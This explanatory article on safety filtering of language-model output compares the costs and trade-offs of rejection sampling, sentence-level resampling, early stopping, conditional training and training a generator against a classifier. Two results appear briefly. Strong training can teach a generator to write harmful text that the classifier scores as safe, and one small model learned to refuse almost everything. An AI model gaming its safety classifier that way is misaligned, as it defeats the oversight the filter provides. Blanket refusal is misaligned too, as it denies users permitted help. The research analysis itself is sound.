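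They report needing few retries on two of their four datasets. On a third, made up of statements of harmful intent, one method had the model rewrite the message in the third person before answering. The test set had 1,000 prompts, but that method's confidence intervals are about as wide as 700 would give, so it seems to have lost about 300. Its results therefore cover a different set of prompts than the results of methods that lost few.

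### Why long texts cost much more

Suppose that each sentence of a story passes the classifier 70% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that all ten sentences of a draft pass is 0.7^10, or 2.8%, so a program that redraws whole stories needs about 35 drafts on average. With a limit of 20 drafts, it would fail to produce an acceptable story 56% of the time. The table shows how much text each of three methods generates on average to produce one acceptable story.

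| Method | Sentences written for a 10-sentence story | For a 20-sentence story |
|---|---|---|
| Finish every draft, then redraw the whole story | 354 | About 25,000 |
| Abandon a draft at its first rejected sentence and start again | 115 | About 4,200 |
| Redraw only the rejected sentence | 14 | 29 |

Rejections would cluster in violent stories, so peaceful ones would take much less computation than this, while a war story filtered as a whole might never pass.

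Abandoning a draft at its first rejected sentence doesn't change the distribution of finished stories, because that draft would have failed anyway. Redrawing only the rejected sentence can change the distribution, because whole-story resampling favors openings that are usually followed by text that passes, whereas sentence-by-sentence resampling keeps any opening that passes and redraws each later sentence until one passes.

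In the earlier example of battles and picnics, filtering whole stories left only 10% battles. Redrawing single sentences would keep battles at half, as deleting the forbidden word did, but it can also take more computation. Suppose each story has two sentences, and the second passes 10% of the time after a battle and 90% of the time after a picnic. Redrawing single sentences then takes an average of 6.6 sentences per accepted story instead of 4, because half of the stories are battles, which need an average of ten attempts at the second sentence. If an opening has no acceptable continuation, the program has to redraw the opening or stop without finishing the story.

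### Waiting for a verdict

A filter that checks whole replies has to hold back text that a chat system would normally show as it is generated. If a model generates 50 tokens per second, a reader waits 10 seconds for a 500-token reply that passes on the first attempt, and 25 seconds on average if the filter accepts 40% of replies.

Checking one sentence at a time makes the delay much shorter. A 25-token sentence takes half a second to write, or 0.7 seconds on average if 70% of sentences pass, and most people take longer than that to read one. The reader would notice a pause only in passages where few sentences pass. At an acceptance rate of 10%, each sentence takes 5 seconds on average.

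However, an operator who shows sentences as they pass the filter must resample sentence by sentence, which produces a different distribution from resampling whole answers. A classifier that scores text as it appears and blocks it instead of resampling avoids this problem, but the user may see only part of an answer.

### Stopping weak drafts early

Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, reduced the cost of best-of-n by scoring drafts before they were finished. Their method relies on the fact that short drafts take up little memory, so a GPU (the type of chip that runs these models) can start far more drafts than it could finish:

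1. Start a very large number of drafts at once, for example 5,000.
2. When the GPU is about to run out of memory, score all the unfinished drafts with a reward model.
3. Stop the lowest-scoring share, such as half, and continue the rest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the remaining drafts are finished, then return the one with the highest score.

This works only if early scores predict final ones. One prompt asked how to hack into a bank account. A draft that began by refusing scored 2.92 when unfinished and 8.19 when complete, while one that began to describe what hackers do scored −1.88 and −0.50. In a test with 1,000 drafts, stopping every draft that scored lower at 256 tokens than the eventual winner did at that point would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens. But a real system can't use that cutoff, because it doesn't know in advance which draft will win.

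With one pair of generator and reward model, the working method still reached scores on a single GPU for which best-of-n would have needed 16 to 32 GPUs in a similar time. Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo compare answers from speculative rejection and from best-of-3,840 with those from best-of-120. Averaged over three generators, the win rate over best-of-120 was 66% for speculative rejection and 63% for best-of-3,840. For Mistral-7B, however, best-of-3,840 did better, at 76% to 69%. For the one generator already trained to follow instructions, speculative rejection's win rate was only 55.5%, partly because that generator's answers were shorter, which left fewer chances to stop weak drafts.

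These savings are relative to a method that uses a lot of computation. The same GPU could have finished 120 ordinary answers at once, so using all of it for one prompt still takes far more computation than drawing two or three times. A harm filter with a 40% acceptance rate doesn't have several thousand drafts to choose from, so it can save only the computation for the unwritten remainder of each bad draft, as in the second row of the table above.

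Scoring unfinished drafts also creates a new kind of false positive. A draft that reads "He shot" may go on to describe an injury, or it may continue "her a worried glance". If the program stops every draft that looks dangerous, it discards some that would have turned out harmless, and its outputs no longer follow the generator's distribution conditioned on passing the original filter.

### Filters that read unfinished text

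One way to limit such mistakes is to reject a draft only when its opening already contains a known error. Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, built filters of this kind automatically, on the theory that a given model makes most of its mistakes in a few repetitive ways:

1. Draw between 50 and 500 outputs from the generator on a type of task.
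2. Check each finished output with a reliable test, such as whether a program compiles, and group the failures by cause.
3. Have a larger language model write short Python functions that recognise each kind of failure from unfinished text.
4. Keep only the functions that reject at most 1% of valid outputs.
5. Repeat the process with the filters switched on, because removing one kind of error can expose another.

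At deployment, the program runs every function on the text as the generator produces it. If any function rejects the text, the program discards the draft and starts again. It also sets the probability of the rejected opening to zero, so later draws can't repeat it.

That memory can save many draws. In the earlier example, where the forbidden word "blood" follows 90% of battles and 10% of picnics, the acceptance rate starts at 50%. After rejecting one battle story, the program removes the path from "battle" to "blood", which held 45% of the probability, and the acceptance rate rises to 91% for the next draw. Accepted stories are still 10% battles, as with ordinary rejection sampling, because the program has removed only texts that the filter would reject.

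The task most similar to safety filtering was summarising conversations between employees and a personnel department without revealing names, phone numbers or other private details. Filtering used 26.5% more tokens than generating one unfiltered summary, averaged over five generators. The filtered summaries contained about as many permitted details as the unfiltered ones.

For programs in MLIR, a specialised language, the average increase in tokens was 60.5%. With one 14-billion-parameter generator, the share of programs that compiled rose from 27.5% to 71%. If the average increase applied to that generator and all drafts were equally long, each program that compiled would take as many tokens as 2.3 ordinary drafts. Redrawing whole programs until one compiled would take 3.6 drafts on average.

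Early checks save little computation when errors appear late in the output. On TypeScript, a more widely used language, token use rose by 400% for Llama 3.1 8B, which often wrote a complete program and then made it invalid by adding an explanation after the code. Token use rose by 914% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 because it made so many mistakes. With filtering, however, Qwen solved 29 of the 50 test problems within ten attempts, up from 16. The filters were trained only to predict whether programs compile, so in this case filtering for code that compiles also improved accuracy.

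Filters that suit one generator can fail on another. One of Qwen's filters rejected any TypeScript answer that started with blank space, because such answers were nearly always empty. Gemma 3 often puts a blank line before a correct answer, so the same filter rejected most of its outputs. An operator who changes the generator would have to recheck the filters.

### Training against the classifier

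If a generator wrote only acceptable text, it would never need to resample. Reinforcement learning can be used to train a generator towards this by adjusting it to earn a higher average reward. If the classifier's approval is the only reward, a generator can earn the maximum reward by always writing the same harmless sentence. Developers usually prevent this by also penalising KL divergence from the original generator.

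With that penalty, the distribution with the best total gives each output y a probability proportional to p(y)·e^(r(y)/β), where p(y) is the output's original probability, r(y) is its reward and β is the weight of the penalty. If the reward is 0 for accepted outputs and −c for rejected ones, training multiplies the odds of rejection by e^(−c/β) and leaves the proportions among accepted outputs unchanged. With c/β = 3, an acceptance rate of 40% rises to 93%. As c/β grows, the distribution approaches the one that rejection sampling gives.

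In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) interprets this kind of training as Bayesian inference, with the pretrained model as the prior and human preferences as the evidence. In theory, then, training and filtering have the same target, and training does most of the computation once, before deployment, instead of for every reply.

Training reaches that target only approximately, and it loses three properties of filtering. First, a filter never shows an output that its classifier rejects. Second, an operator can change the filter's threshold in a moment, without retraining the generator. Third, filtering keeps the relative probabilities of all accepted outputs, so answers on unrelated subjects stay as they were. Training adjusts parameters that the generator uses for everything, so developers have to run their benchmarks again. Strong training can also teach the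 generator to write harmful text that the classifier scores as safe, which is a form of over-optimisation.

### Conditional training

Developers can also use the classifier's scores during pretraining. In conditional training, they score each passage of the training text and mark it as good or bad. The model learns to predict the text that follows each marker. At deployment, the program puts the "good" marker before the output, and the model continues as it learned to after that marker.

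By Bayes' rule, the probability of a text given the "good" marker is p(text) × p(good | text) / p(good). If "good" means that the classifier's score is below a threshold, this formula again gives the generator's distribution conditioned on acceptance. A model that learned this distribution perfectly could sample from it in one draw, with no classifier at deployment.

Korbak compared several ways of using preferences in pretraining and found that conditional training gave better alignment and more resistance to adversarial prompts than the others. He also found that using human feedback from the start tends to work better than adding it only in later training.

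Unlike deleting bad documents, conditional training lets the model see all the text, so it can learn facts and vocabulary from passages that it should not imitate. Deletion left Welbl and colleagues' strictest model far behind on the LAMBADA benchmark. But an operator can't add conditional training to a finished generator without further training, and a new definition of harm would require scoring the data again and repeating at least some of the training. The marker also only makes bad text less likely, so the operator still needs a classifier to detect failures.

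### Training the generator to suit its filter

Some developers train the generator and keep the filter. Ball and Haupt argue that rewarding the generator for passing the classifier can leave its outputs near the cutoff, where the classifier is most likely to be wrong. With a threshold of 0.5, an output that scores 0.49 earns the same reward as one that scores 0.01, so training doesn't push scores further below the cutoff. This argument is plausible, but their experiments don't include a generator trained only to avoid rejection, so they don't show how often the problem occurs.

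Their alternative, Boundary Guidance, uses a reward that is the sum of a reward model's rating of the output's usefulness and the distance between the classifier's score and 0.5. The second term favours outputs that the classifier scores as clearly safe or clearly harmful.

Suppose that, for the whole system, showing a harmless answer is worth 1, showing a harmful one is worth −1 and refusing is worth 0. If the classifier's scores are accurate probabilities of harm, an output with a score of 0.05 is worth 0.9, and one with a score of 0.45 is worth only 0.1. At 0.5, showing and refusing are both worth 0. Ball and Haupt prove more generally that an output's value to the system is lowest at the best cutoff and never falls as the score moves away from it.

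But "never falls" does not imply "rises". In this example, an output that scores 0.95 is also worth zero because the system refuses it, yet the distance term rewards it as much as an output that scores 0.05. A generator that produced more of these clearly harmful outputs would need more draws under rejection sampling.

The table shows how the training changed GPT-4.1's ratings of the four models whose outputs Llama Guard 2 filters. The scale runs from 1 to 4 for helpfulness and from 0 to 3 for harmfulness.

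| Generator | Helpfulness before | Change | Harmfulness before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 2.13 | +0.13 | 0.27 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 2.72 | +0.03 | 0.19 | −0.15 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 2.63 | +0.03 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 2.77 | −0.05 | 0.14 | −0.11 |

Harmfulness ratings fell for all four models. The helpfulness gains were statistically significant for the smallest Qwen model and for Gemma, and the largest model's drop in helpfulness was not.

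About half of the prompts were jailbreak attempts, so these averages are a poor guide to ordinary use. On harmless prompts, helpfulness rose by 0.03 to 0.11 for the three larger models but fell by 0.18 for the smallest. The smallest model's overall gain came mostly from jailbreak prompts. On openly harmful requests, helpfulness fell by 0.18 to 0.33 for the three larger models.

It is also unclear how much the distance term contributed. Compared with training on the reward model alone, adding the term clearly reduced harmfulness only for Gemma, and it made the smallest and largest Qwen models slightly but significantly less helpful.

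Using the distance term alone worked about as well for the three larger models, according to GPT-4.1's ratings, but the smallest model learned to refuse almost everything. Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings of the same models showed that helpfulness had fallen for all except the 14-billion-parameter one, so the two judges disagreed on the direction of the change for two of the models. The training answers were at most 96 tokens long, and each result comes from a single training run, so the effect on long answers and the variation between runs are unknown.

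The quality of the classifier mattered more than any of these choices. With a smaller classifier, ShieldGemma-2B, and no reward model, training lowered the helpfulness of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen by 0.89 points. A filter with a poor classifier also rejects good answers, but an operator can fix that by replacing the classifier, whereas a generator trained with a poor classifier has to be retrained.

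Rejection sampling and training could also be combined. If training only made rejected outputs less likely and left the relative probabilities of accepted outputs unchanged, filtering the trained generator would give the same distribution as filtering the original. In the earlier example, where training raised the acceptance rate from 40% to 93%, the average number of draws per accepted output would fall from 2.5 to 1.07, and the classifier would still check every output.
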